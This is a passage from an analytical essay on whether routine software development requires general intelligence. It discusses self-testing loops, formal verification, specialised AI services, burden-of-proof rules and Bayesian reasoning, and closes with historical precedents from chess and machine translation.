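1. The system writes a set of tests for the job, or a benchmark that measures how good the result is.
2. It attempts the job.
3. It runs the tests and reads the failures.
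4. It repairs what failed and runs the tests again, for as long as it keeps making progress.

The tests can be wrong too, so several AI systems can write separate sets, or one system can improve its tests as it works. Greenblatt thinks the loop matters because current systems get confused and make bad decisions fairly often. On many tasks they don't detect the mistake and it ruins the result, but when the tests expose it, they lose only some time.

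A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how large the effect can be. Suppose that a job has 500 steps, that the system gets each step right 99% of the time, and that the steps are independent, so an error in one doesn't affect the chance of an error in another. Without any checking, the whole job succeeds only if all 500 steps go right:

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007, or about 0.7%.

Now suppose that tests catch 95% of the errors and never reject correct work, and that the system retries each failed step until it passes. An attempt has three possible results:

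- It is right, with probability 0.99.
- It is wrong and the tests miss the error, with probability 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005.
- It is wrong and the tests catch the error, with probability 0.0095. The system then tries again.

Only the first two results end a step, so the chance that a finished step is right is

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.0005) ≈ 0.9995,

and the chance that all 500 are right is about 0.9995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78, or 78%. The system has become no better at any single step, and the retries add only about five attempts to the whole job.

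The result depends heavily on the quality of the tests. The job succeeds only about 8% of the time if they catch half of the errors, and about 95% of the time if they catch 99%. It also depends on how good the system is at each step. If the system gets a hard step right once in ten attempts and the tests catch 95% of errors, the version that finally passes is right only about 69% of the time, because each of the many wrong versions has a chance of passing. Real errors also aren't independent. A system that has misunderstood the request will probably repeat the misunderstanding on every retry, and may have written it into the tests.

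Chollet and colleagues report a case in which such a loop improved results. The company Poetiq put one around Google's Gemini 3 Pro without changing the model, and its score on the second version of Chollet's puzzles rose from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. They also describe a network that improves its answer over up to 16 rounds and solved 45% of the puzzles in the first version. It could only solve puzzles, and it had just 7 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with billions in large language models. The success of such a narrow program on a test of general intelligence is some evidence that repeated correction can substitute for breadth, at least on small, self-contained problems.

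Greenblatt's account also suggests that a system's ability to check its work as it goes matters more than its developers' ability to check that work during training. He compares tasks that the system can easily check itself, tasks that only the developers can check when they train it, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. Performance seems to drop most between the first kind and the second. In his own trials, agents did what looked like months of useful work on large projects that they could easily check themselves.

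### What the tests leave out

The objection is that tests capture only part of what people want from software. The three tickets show this problem to different degrees.

| Ticket | What an automatic test can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a logged error | The conditions that caused the error no longer cause it | Whether the change removed the cause or only hid it |
| Move the cache | The new provider returns the right data fast enough | Whether the new settings will cope with a surge in traffic that nobody simulated |
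| Add cancellation | A cancelled scan stops, and the rest of the product keeps working | Whether the customer should pay for the part that ran |

More testing could not answer the question about payment. Once somebody has decided it, a test can check that the code follows the decision, but the test will pass just as easily if the decision is wrong.

Greenblatt accepts much of this. He limits his claims to tasks that are easy to check and don't require many new ideas. He thinks current systems are rather bad at taste and judgement, which he describes as making good decisions in cases that aren't straightforward, and that these are improving much more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks. He finds that poor taste is often the main obstacle on loosely specified programming tasks, and that it lowers code quality even when the specification is very good. He adds that some software is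 hard to build by small repairs, such as systems whose parts run at the same time on many machines. That approach works well for a lot of other software, which consists of many separate chores.

O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* raises the possibility that verification will prove harder than training the models was. Karpathy also describes a bottleneck that checking doesn't remove. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes him as saying that he is becoming the bottleneck himself, because he still has to know what to build, why it is worth doing and how to direct his agents.

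Developers do get feedback on their judgement when customers complain, reviewers reject changes, or systems break down. But this feedback is too slow and scarce for a machine to practise on thousands of times. Human developers learn from it, often from a handful of bad experiences, and learning a lot from a few examples is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. This gives defenders of the necessity claim a good argument. If a developer's judgement can only be learned from scarce feedback on the job, a system that needs a lot of practice will not acquire it.

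This may not be the only way. Companies have years of recorded code reviews, and a model could learn to imitate the reviewers. Karpathy calls imitation a weaker method than practice, but it might be enough to match a median engineer's judgement about familiar kinds of change. The verification argument is therefore convincing for the testable parts of a ticket but unproven for the rest.

### Splitting the work among specialists

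Eric Drexler, a researcher on the long-term future of technology, proposes a way to organise software development that does not depend on one system being good at everything. In *Breaking Software Bottlenecks*, an AI Prospects essay from around the time of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), he finds a workflow of specialised services more realistic than a single model that outperforms people at writing, criticising, testing and debugging code. A large language model would talk to the customer, ask clarifying questions and write instructions for other models, each adapted to one part of development. Ordinary software would pass the work between them, run tests and send the customer's comments back into the process. AI would make most of the intermediate products for use by other AI.

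For the cache ticket, one model might list the old provider's settings, another translate them for the new provider, and a third write tests that compare the two. None of them would need to know why the company has a cache. The argument against the necessity claim is that if narrow systems can do every part of a job, and a fixed procedure can combine the parts, then narrow systems can do the whole job.

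Drexler thinks that automating the way people usually program isn't enough, because human programmers also write buggy and insecure code. He proposes using formal methods, mathematical techniques for showing that a program meets its specification. The AI would write the program together with a proof, and a small, simple program called a proof checker would accept or reject the proof. People would have to trust the checker and the hardware, but not the AI. Programmers have already used formal methods for compilers and operating systems, including seL4, a verified operating system core. But few people have the expertise, and writing proofs by hand is expensive.

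Proofs also suit machine learning. Drexler compares the task to playing Go with unlimited chances to take back a move, because a bad choice lengthens the search but can't put an error in the final product. In the calculation above, a proof checker would catch 100% of the errors that the specification rules out, so the number of steps would no longer limit the chance of success.

But a proof covers only what the specification states. If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a proof checker would rightly accept a program that always returns an empty list. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A missing requirement like this is easy to notice for sorting, but much harder to notice for the behaviour of a whole product.

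Someone must therefore write the specification, and someone must divide up the work. Drexler recognises the specification problem and gives a different answer for each of three situations:

- **Wishes that everyone shares.** Programs shouldn't crash, hang or let intruders in, and they should handle personal data lawfully. Customers need to do almost nothing here. Fixing a logged crash partly falls under this heading.
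- **Replacing existing software.** What the old system does is a guide to what the new one should do, so people need to say little, and can say it informally. Moving a cache is similar.
- **New functions.** AI systems ask questions, simulate the behaviour, point out side effects and suggest alternatives, and people choose. Cancellation belongs here. Where mistakes could be disastrous, as in aircraft control, Drexler wants formal deliberation by institutions as well.

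This is a reasonable answer for the error and the cache. For cancellation, it leaves the decisions to people, but so does ordinary development. A fair comparison would test whether the machine needs more help than a human developer and whether it asks about the right things. Brooks's point that the hard part is deciding what to say applies to both the machine and the developer.

A bigger problem for this argument is that Drexler assigns the questions to what he calls a "generalist" model. In his design, the models that write and check code don't need general abilities, but that need may just move to the model that deals with the customer. The dispute remains over whether that one model needs anything like general intelligence, or only training on a wide range of text and some training in asking questions.

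Dividing up the work is easier for routine tickets, which a company can divide the same way every time, than for a project like Newman's Scalyr, where people kept changing the division as they learned.

### Turning the process into software

A system of specialists still needs someone to write down how they should work together. In *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact*, Frattini, Feldt and Lenberg (2026) imagine a future in which companies have written down the whole development process, partly as documents that give the context and partly as "executable skills", instructions that an AI agent can carry out. Together with the agents, these would form a *software engine*, a system that produces and updates other software from requirements and users' requests. People would maintain the engine instead of working on the products directly. In the final stage, the engine would be part of the product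 and adapt it to its users.

For the scanning company, one document might record that billing counts only completed scans. A skill for stopping a running job might have the agent list everything that waits for the job to finish, ask the product manager about payment, and test what happens to partial results. If a cancelled scan later produced a wrong bill, the engineers would correct the bill and also update the skill, which would help with every later cancellation feature. This partly answers Newman's concern that agents forget what they learn between tasks, because the lesson stays in the skill.

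The idea of treating a software process as software goes back to the 1980s. Earlier attempts required exact instructions, and people had to fill whatever gaps remained. Language models can follow incomplete instructions in ordinary language and fill the gaps themselves. Frattini and colleagues think this ability both makes the scenario possible and limits it. The agents may fill a gap badly, and the written process doesn't protect against that.

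They present the complete version as a deliberately extreme scenario. They claim only that, for some types of systems and a growing share of requests, an engine could become as reliable as the human process and cheaper. Safety-critical systems might follow later, if at all. Where the necessary knowledge is hard to write down, the engine would have to pass the request to a person. They give Lovable and Replit Agent as existing examples of services that build and update simple web applications from descriptions in ordinary language.

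Frattini and colleagues discussed the scenario with four senior practitioners, from finance, medical technology, the car industry and telecommunications. Three rated its plausibility five out of five, and one of them said building this way was already the convention for new items. The engineer from the car industry rated it two, arguing that people know more than they can say, an idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. That engineer expected software engineering to be automated in some way, but thought some of the skill involved could never be written down.

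The high scores are weak evidence because three of the four people had jobs specifically about AI, the researcher who presented the scenario also collected the ratings, and "plausible" meant only that the scenario might happen. The disagreement is more informative because it raises the problem Naur described, in which group B had excellent documents and still missed the point of the compiler's design. A software engine would have one advantage over group B, because its engineers could keep revising the documents after each failure. A planned prototype for a limited class of systems would test which skills can be captured this way.

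The fewer routine requests the engine has to pass to people, the more the proposal weakens the necessity claim. The engine might do the routine work itself and pass on only unusual requests, such as a feature for a business nobody has worked in before. But if the judgement needed for most cancellation tickets can't be written down, it will have to pass those on too. People would then still do the hard part of routine work, and the engine would only type the code.

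### Would such a system have general intelligence?

Suppose a system combining all three ideas handled ordinary tickets as well as a median engineer. This would refute the claim that software development requires general intelligence only if the system lacked general intelligence.

If general intelligence means the statistical factor *g*, a system's success with software tickets would not show whether it has general intelligence, because *g* applies to populations and not to single machines. A system that uses test-writing, proofs or written skills would not necessarily do well at anything else.

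In Chollet's sense of intelligence, the answer depends on how the system handles what it hasn't met before. In a 2025 talk reported in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compares skill to driving on an existing road network, and intelligence to building roads to new places. A system that solves tickets with stored knowledge and corrects itself with tests is mostly using existing roads. Still, Chollet doesn't treat the distinction as all or nothing. ARC Prize credits the reasoning systems of 2025 with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve problems new to them.

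Results on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's test, give some idea of how far a model's skill can exceed its ability to learn. In this version, players have to work out games without instructions. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, every leading model tested by spring 2026 scored below 1%, while people solved the same games. Yet Greenblatt was getting months' worth of checkable programming from models of the same period. We would expect this if programming depends more on knowledge and checking than on efficient learning. The comparison covers only the models of that time, and a coding system built on a model that did well at such games would not be a clear example of skill without the ability to learn.

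The system could fall well short of human-level breadth. Dubach writes that such models are extremely good at code and mathematics, yet go wrong on whether to walk 50 metres to a car wash. If a system with gaps like that completed the tickets, it could refute the claim that software development requires human-level breadth.

Developers may never deliberately build a narrow system. Every design described here uses large language models, which learn from text about nearly everything. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Toner asks how much practice on automatically graded work will improve performance on other tasks. If it helps a lot, training models to do the tickets will also make them more general. The first system to do all the tickets may then have so many other abilities that no one can tell from it whether a narrower one would have been enough.

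## Who should bear the burden of proof

People tend to argue about who has to prove what when even a working system might not settle the dispute. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) reports a complaint from Gaskins, who studied how American courts shift the burden of proof. Gaskins thought that more and more public argument took the form "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". Both sides of the dispute over software development can argue that way. One can say that it needs general intelligence because nobody has built a narrow system that does it. The other can say that AI will soon do it because nobody has proved that it needs general intelligence.

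Bodlović (2020) describes the burden of proof, broadly, as a party's obligation to support a position once an opponent challenges it. In *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, the philosopher Aijaz and colleagues distinguish two obligations that people often run together, having enough evidence for what one thinks and presenting that evidence to others. Someone who mentions that dinosaurs are extinct should have grounds for thinking so, but nobody expects them to defend it. These writers were not discussing software, so applying their rules to this dispute requires interpretation.

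### Three rules that disagree

The oldest rule is that whoever asserts must prove. *I Don't* (2002), a study of how ordinary people judge arguments, traces it to antiquity. The rule puts an equal burden on anyone who says that software development requires general intelligence, that narrower abilities are enough, or that AI will automate programming by 2030. Only someone who asserts nothing avoids this burden, so the rule mostly rewards careful wording, such as "I'm just not convinced that AI can do this". Aijaz and colleagues reject it as a general principle because people don't have to defend obvious assertions, and they need grounds for their beliefs whether or not they voice them. A manager who never criticizes coding agents but turns down every request to try one still needs a reason.

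Another rule puts the burden on whoever departs from the accepted view. *Burden Of Proof* (1998), a conference paper on argumentation, calls this a principle of inertia, because only change needs justifying. The rule is practical, since nobody has time to reopen every question. The paper adds that the accepted view can vary with the audience, and in this dispute it probably does. Engineers who have seen several generations of programming tools fall short may want proof from anyone who says the next one will replace them. At a company that builds coding agents, a new employee who thought software development needed general intelligence would probably have to explain why. The rule can be unclear even within one audience. It is accepted practice that people are responsible for software, but that doesn't mean they accept any particular view about what the work requires.

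The remaining rule looks at what a mistake would cost. Aijaz and colleagues give the example of a man who needs a ladder to clean some gutters. If he wrongly believes that the ladder is safe, he may die, while if he wrongly believes that it is unsafe, the gutters stay dirty. So anyone who wants him to climb it needs good evidence that it is safe, and nobody needs evidence that it is unsafe. One can put this as a formula. Suppose that acting on a claim gains *B* if the claim is true and loses *C* if it is false, while doing nothing gains and loses nothing. Acting pays on average only if the probability *p* that the claim is true satisfies

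*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Two decisions about AI and software, with invented numbers, show how differently this can turn out:

- A company is considering letting an agent change its billing system without review. Each correct change saves one hour of a reviewer's time, and each wrong one costs 19 hours of repairs. The company should be at least 95% sure that a change will be right, so the burden falls on whoever trusts the agent.
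- A government is considering a retraining scheme for programmers. The scheme wastes one unit of money if automation doesn't come and saves nine if it does. It pays if the chance of automation is above 10%, so the burden falls on whoever says that there is nothing to prepare for.

This rule is about action more than belief. A man who refuses to climb the ladder can remain undecided about whether it is safe. The rule also has little bearing on the necessity claim, because few decisions depend on that claim. The company needs to know whether the agent will get the billing right, whether or not that takes general intelligence.

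### One counterexample is enough

The rules conflict on who should bear the burden of proof, and the claims also differ in what it takes to prove or refute them. The necessity claim covers every possible narrow system, so one counterexample is enough to refute it.

Aijaz and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of defending an impossibility claim with a story about the pianist Edward Steuermann. After a concert, a man told Steuermann he had written an essay on why nobody can play twelve-tone music (a modern style without a key) from memory. Steuermann said he played it from memory himself. The man thought for a moment and replied, "You're lying".

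If Steuermann was telling the truth, the essay was wrong. Someone who defends the necessity claim against a working system has a little more room, because they can deny either that the system did the work or that it lacks general intelligence. Either reply could be correct. Somebody may have picked easy tickets for a demonstration, or quietly corrected the results. But Aijaz and colleagues point out that Steuermann could easily have proved his honesty, since there was a piano in the room and everyone knew the piece. The equivalent test for software is to let the doubter choose the tickets.

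Failures so far support the necessity claim, but only weakly. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, the psychologists Oaksford and Hahn (2004) examine arguments that draw a conclusion from missing evidence, such as that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Oaksford and Hahn conclude that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound, and that other arguments of the same form are good. In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) use drug trials to explain the difference. "This drug is not toxic, because no trial found toxic effects" is a strong argument if the trials would very probably have revealed any toxic effects, and a poor one otherwise.

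Something's absence from a list is strong evidence when the list should be complete. If a railway timetable doesn't include Hatfield among a train's stops, a passenger can conclude that the train won't stop there. The history of AI is nothing like a complete list of possible machines. Developers have tried a small number of designs, and most of those in the last few years have been variations on the large language model.

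A long run of failures to build a narrow system that does routine software work can be strong evidence for the necessity claim, but only if the attempts had a real chance of succeeding. Suppose that, if such a system were possible, there is a 20% chance that somebody would have built one by now. The probability that none exists is then 80% if the necessity claim is false and 100% if it is true. The lack of a system is therefore only 1.25 times as likely if the claim is true, which raises a 30% belief in the claim to about 35%. If the search had been thorough enough to raise the chance of success to 90%, the lack of a system would be ten times as likely if the claim is true, and the 30% belief would rise to about 81%.

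The reliability of the source also matters. Hahn and colleagues had 73 people rate short dialogues on topics such as privatising public transport, on a scale from 0 to 10. Arguments from positive evidence averaged 4.53, only slightly more than the 4.27 for arguments from negative evidence. Arguments with a reliable source averaged 5.58, and those with an unreliable one 3.21. These ratings only show what people find convincing, but giving more weight to reliable sources also seems reasonable for reports about AI. A careful trial of a coding agent should count for more than one engineer's good or bad afternoon with it.

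"AI will soon automate programming" is a separate claim. It can be true or false whichever way the question of necessity turns out:

| | AI soon automates programming | AI does not soon automate programming |
|---|---|---|
| **The necessity claim is true** | Developers build AGI soon, and it does the work | AGI takes decades, and the automation of software work has to wait for it |
| **The necessity claim is false** | Narrower systems take over the work | Narrower systems could do the work, but nobody builds them, or they cost too much, or companies don't trust them |

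Refuting the necessity claim rules out the top row but leaves both cells in the bottom row. Choosing between them requires evidence about prices, reliability and employers.

### Turing on what machines will never do

People were making claims like the necessity claim before there was a software industry. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including using words properly, learning from experience, having a sense of humour, and doing something really new. He observed that people usually offered no support for these claims. He suspected that they had seen machines that each had one narrow purpose and were useless for anything slightly different, and had concluded that all machines must be like that.

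Turing thought that many of these limits came from small storage. Until fairly recently, he wrote, machines that could store even a thousand digits had been very rare. He thought the complaint that machines could not vary their behaviour much was just a way of saying that they could not store much. He compared such reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

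A modern version would be to observe that the coding agents of 2025 forgot everything between sessions and conclude that no narrow system could ever keep track of a long project. The agents did forget, but this was due to how developers had built them.

Turing found the right distinction in a remark by the physicist Douglas Hartree. In the nineteenth century, Ada Lovelace had written that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Hartree commented that this did not rule out building a machine that could think for itself, but that the machines built or planned at the time did not seem to have that property. The commenter on *AI 2027* made a similarly modest claim about the chatbots of 2025, and that claim needs far less support than the necessity claim.

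Turing also gave an example of how little a failed search can prove. On the computer at Manchester he had set up a small program that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for a number they hadn't tried. He was answering people who said that human behaviour follows no laws, and his point was that we can never say we have searched enough to rule such laws out. Likewise, if there is a method for doing software work, people could search for a long time without finding it.

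This reply answers someone who argues only from past failures, but not someone who has a reason why every narrow system must fail, as followers of Naur believe they have. Such a reason has to be judged on its merits. Turing's warning about small samples also applies to his own side, because a person who sees AI scores rise for three years and assumes that they will keep rising is generalising from a small sample.

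Turing also did not think he had shown that machines would succeed, and he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments. He had predicted that in about fifty years a computer would do well enough in his conversation test that an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. He wrote that the only really satisfactory support for this prediction would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. He saw no harm in publishing conjectures as long as the author made clear which statements were conjectures.

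### The case for each allocation

There are several reasons to put the burden of proof on those who assert that software development requires general intelligence. The philosopher William Lycan, whom Aijaz and colleagues quote, holds that a theorist who calls something impossible owes an argument unless the impossibility is obvious. People who assert the requirement are calling it impossible for a machine to develop software without general intelligence, and nothing about moving a cache makes this obvious. Lycan's rule could mean that people may believe in the possibility without any evidence, which Aijaz and colleagues call very controversial. They think it more charitable to treat such rules as guides to discussion, so that people who accept the possibility don't have to add more support for it unless their opponents say something new.

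People sometimes prove that a whole class of machines can't do something, so defenders who feel this burden is unfair wouldn't have to examine every possible machine to meet it. Turing describes his own result that any digital computer with unlimited storage will answer some yes-or-no questions about other machines' behaviour wrongly or never answer them. He adds that nobody had shown human minds to be free of similar limits. The necessity claim needs an argument that covers machines nobody has built and doesn't also rule out human programmers, though it needn't be a mathematical proof. Defenders who find this too demanding could make a weaker claim, such as that systems of the current design won't do ordinary tickets within five years.

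One argument for putting the burden of proof on people who predict automation is that they often want something from their audience. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* discusses an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, in which *A* wants *M* to invest in some property and *B* is against it. If *M* remains in doubt, *M* keeps the money and *B* wins without saying anything. Wigmore says that *A* carries the "risk of nonpersuasion". People who predict that AI will soon automate programming carry the same risk when they want investment, smaller teams or new laws, because they won't get them if their audience remains in doubt. So does somebody who predicts the opposite and wants a student to spend four years learning to program.

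AI companies also hold much of the evidence. Aijaz and colleagues explain that tax authorities ask taxpayers to document their income because taxpayers have the records, and it would be inefficient for anyone else to look for them. A company that says its agents do most of its programming knows how many of the agents' changes its engineers rejected, which outsiders can only guess.

Predicting automation by a given date also means claiming that, by then, it will be possible to build the system, someone will have built it, it will be cheap and reliable enough, and employers will have adopted it. If each of these has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

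A third position is that neither side bears a special burden. The 2010 paper reports that Hahn and Oaksford criticised a "hasty transference" of the idea from law to ordinary argument. A court needs a rule for inconclusive evidence because it has to reach a verdict, but a discussion can end with one person 40% sure and another 60% sure. The paper itself defends the transfer, arguing that everyday arguments and trials share an underlying structure. That defence seems right for Wigmore's investor, who has to decide something, but less convincing for someone who only wants to know whether software work requires general intelligence. Aijaz and colleagues agree that when truth is the only aim, both sides need evidence of the same standard, because whatever makes a claim more probable makes its denial less probable by the same amount.

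A forecaster can therefore start with a probability, perhaps based on the track record of earlier claims about what machines could not do, and update it as evidence comes in. One objection is that the numbers are made up. Hahn and Oaksford (2006) answer in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* that the scale can be as coarse as the problem allows. Five points, from "very unlikely" at 0.1 to "almost certain" at 0.9, are often enough.

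It is harder to say where someone with no information should start. Even "fifty-fifty" depends on how the options are divided. Hahn and Oaksford illustrate this with an urn that holds white and coloured balls in unknown proportions, where the coloured balls are red or blue in equal numbers. If each option gets an equal probability, white gets one half when the options are white and coloured, but one third when they are white, red and blue. Similarly, the claim that software development needs general intelligence starts at 50% if the options are "needs general intelligence" and "doesn't". It starts at 33% if they are "needs general intelligence", "needs broad ability within software" and "needs only familiar solutions", even though the evidence is the same. The starting point matters less as evidence builds up, unless a person starts at 0% or 100%, which no evidence can change.

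Probabilities seem the better way to decide what to believe about the necessity claim, but rules about burdens are still useful for deciding who should produce the next piece of evidence and when somebody knows enough to act. As the 2010 paper explains, lawyers distinguish the burden of persuading the court, which stays with one party throughout a trial, from the burden of producing evidence, which can move between the parties. It would be sensible to do something similar here, so that defenders of the necessity claim always have to make the general case for it. If a critic presented a system that seemed to be a counterexample, the defenders would then have to produce evidence either that the system had hidden help or that it has general intelligence after all.

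### A worked example

Suppose a system fails several tests of general intelligence, none of which involves software, and then completes routine software work to a professional standard. Suppose this result is ten times more likely if software development does not require general intelligence than if it does. All the numbers here are illustrative.

The calculation is easiest with odds, where the odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for changing probabilities in the light of evidence, then becomes

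new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which here is 1/10. For two people who start on opposite sides:

- One is 70% confident in the necessity claim. The odds fall from 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.33 to 0.233, which is a probability of about 19%.
- The other is 30% confident. The odds fall from 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43 to 0.043, which is a probability of about 4%.

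They still disagree, but both now think the claim is probably false. They can also agree on how strong the evidence was, since it divided each person's odds by ten. Hahn and Oaksford consider this an advantage of the approach, because it separates how much an argument should change people's beliefs from what they believed before. A second result of equal strength would lower their probabilities to about 2% and 0.4%, but only if it were independent of the first. Results from two agents built on the same language model and given the same tests would not be independent.

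One may wonder why the likelihood ratio isn't zero, given that a single counterexample refutes the claim. The reason is that nobody can be certain of having found one. Tests of general intelligence make mistakes, and here is one way to arrive at the factor of ten. If the claim is true, a system that has done the work must have general intelligence, so it can only have failed the tests by mistake. Suppose that this happens 5% of the time. If the claim is false, the system may or may not have general intelligence. Suppose that the chances are even, and that 95% of systems without general intelligence fail the tests. The chance that the system fails is then

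0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5,

and 0.5 is ten times 0.05.

The result is much weaker evidence if the tests are poor. If they wrongly failed half of all generally intelligent systems, the result would be only about 1.45 times as likely if the necessity claim were false as if it were true, and someone who started out 70% confident in the claim would fall no further than about 62%. Doubts about whether the system really did the work without help would weaken the evidence in a similar way. So someone who wants to refute the claim should want good tests of general intelligence as much as impressive software.

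### Claims that no result could refute

The example works only because the tests are unrelated to software. If a defender counts success at coding as proof of general intelligence, the necessity claim becomes true by definition. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the believer who started at 70% stays there, whatever anybody builds.

Hahn and Oaksford explain that "God exists, because God exists" is logically valid but can't change anyone's confidence in its conclusion. "This system must have general intelligence, because it did work that requires general intelligence" has the same defect when people disagree about whether the work requires it.

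A defender can make the necessity claim safe by counting the ability to do a programmer's job as general intelligence, but then the claim is no use for forecasting. People sometimes reason that programmers' jobs are safe for decades because AGI is decades away. Under this definition, the premise already assumes the conclusion. To forecast from the necessity claim, one needs a way to tell how close general intelligence is without looking at how well AI develops software.

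A subtler version appears after a test. A defender names some tests in advance, a system fails them but still completes the tickets, and the defender decides that the tests must have been wrong. They may well have been, but there should be separate evidence, such as the system passing when given the same problems in a different format. The argument is circular if the only reason for blaming the tests is the claim that the work requires general intelligence.

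Opponents of the claim can make the matching mistake. Turing noticed that people were rarely impressed when he described how a machine could do one of the things on their list, because they thought that any mechanical method must be "rather base". Someone who dismisses every system as mere text prediction, however widely it can learn, can always say that the job needed no general intelligence. Anyone who believes both that the tickets require general intelligence and that no machine can have it must deny that a machine ever completed them, as the man after the concert denied that Steuermann could play from memory.

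Aijaz and colleagues discuss claims that believers can defend against any evidence. Someone who thinks the Crimean War was faked, for example, can always answer that the documents are fakes too. They conclude that the believer should have to present the evidence, since trying to refute such a theory almost certainly won't bring anyone closer to the truth. The claim that software development requires general intelligence becomes like this only if people leave the meaning of "general intelligence" open until they have seen the results.

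### What each side would have to show

Someone who asserts that software development requires general intelligence would have to:

- say which sense of general intelligence they mean, and name tests for it that do not involve software
- give a reason why any system that fails those tests would also fail at ordinary tickets, including systems that nobody has built yet
- check that the reason does not also rule out competent human programmers, who misread requests and struggle with unfamiliar code too
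- say in advance what work, done to what standard, they would accept as a counterexample.

Someone who asserts that narrower abilities are enough would have to:

- present a system that completes whole tickets, including finding out what the request means, on products and tickets that its developers did not choose
- show that people did not supply the hard parts along the way
- show that the system fails the tests that defenders named, and that it fails for lack of ability and not because of the tests' format
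- or, without such a system, explain how narrow parts could do all of the work, and accept that a design on paper is weaker evidence than a working example.

Someone who predicts that AI will soon automate programming, or that it won't, would have to:

- give a date, and say what share of the work they mean
- attach a probability to the prediction
- offer evidence about cost, reliability and adoption in ordinary companies, as well as about what AI systems can do in tests
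- say what result in the next year or two would change their mind.

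## How earlier claims of this kind turned out

Long before coding agents existed, people made claims about what machines could never do or would soon do, and both doubters and optimists made bad mistakes. Their record can help a forecaster choose a starting probability for the claim that routine software work needs general intelligence, and for the separate claim that AI will soon automate programming.

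### Chess

In 1958 the early AI researchers Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual work. Douglas Hofstadter went further in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), in a passage that Davis quotes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter thought that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. Programs that good "will be programs of general intelligence", he wrote, and one of them might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He called this a speculation. It has the same form as the necessity claim, with championship chess in place of routine software work.

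There were technical reasons to doubt that a simple method would work. As the Computer History Museum explains, chess has far too many possible continuations for the slow computers of the time to search them all. Newell and Simon proposed heuristics, the rules of thumb that people use to solve problems. Claude Shannon suggested using knowledge of the game to discard many moves early. He was also among the first to use minimax, which is still the basis of most chess programs:

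1. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth.
2. It scores each final position with a formula, for example by counting the pieces.
3. It assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program.
4. It plays the move whose worst outcome is best.

Suppose move A leads to a score of +5 or −4, depending on the opponent's reply, and move B leads to +1 or 0. The opponent would answer A with the reply that gives −4, so the program plays B.

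The difficulty is the number of positions. If each player has about 30 legal moves at every turn, looking two moves ahead for each side means scoring 30⁴ = 810,000 positions, and looking four moves ahead means scoring 30⁸, or about 656 billion. Programs can skip many lines of play that could not affect the choice of move, but a deep search still needs a very fast machine.

IBM built the chess computer Deep Blue. *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* reports IBM's own description, that Kasparov plays with insight and imagination while Deep Blue just cranks out billions of possibilities. IBM had a reason to be modest, since a frightening machine would have hurt its image, but Davis describes Deep Blue in much the same way. It could only produce an extremely good next move. It couldn't learn, or answer a question such as whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one.

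Davis wrote after Kasparov beat Deep Blue in their 1996 match. He thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had stepped back from the game, worked out where Deep Blue was weak and exploited it. Davis allowed that a later program might overcome this advantage within chess, and an improved Deep Blue did so in 1997. Championship chess turned out not to require the ability to step back, though that ability may still matter a great deal elsewhere.

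Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes Hofstadter's later view that Deep Blue's success reveals nothing about how people play chess. That is a fair criticism of using chess programs to study the mind. But his 1979 prediction about what a champion program would have to be was wrong.

In 1958, Simon and Newell forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to AGIRecord, a website that collects AI predictions, but it took 39. Their confidence rested on a handful of early programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces a lecture in which Simon mentions one that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A and another that found proofs of theorems. These were real achievements, but neither was much evidence of how long it would take a computer to beat a world champion. Langlois's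 *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002) reports that in 1994 Simon still held that chess was the only one of his predictions that had not come true.

### Translation and driving

Translation is a less clear precedent. In 1960, before the term "AI-complete" existed, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. His example was a child who finds his toy box in a pen. A translator has to know that a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen to work out that "pen" here means an enclosure. Bar-Hillel thought a program would need a huge stock of such everyday knowledge, and that nobody could supply it.

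Sixteen years later, the magazine Computers and People (1976) printed a letter from Phyllis Eakin disputing its statement that the programming profession had largely given up on machine translation. She wrote that a company called LATSEC had not given up. She was right that the work would continue, but it took decades for machine translation to become good enough for most everyday purposes.

Language models usually handle sentences like Bar-Hillel's, and they translate ordinary text between major languages well. His standard was higher, because he wanted translations as good as a competent person's with nobody correcting them. Machines have met that standard for a lot of text but not all of it, and people still have good reason to check the output for contracts, literature and languages with little written material.

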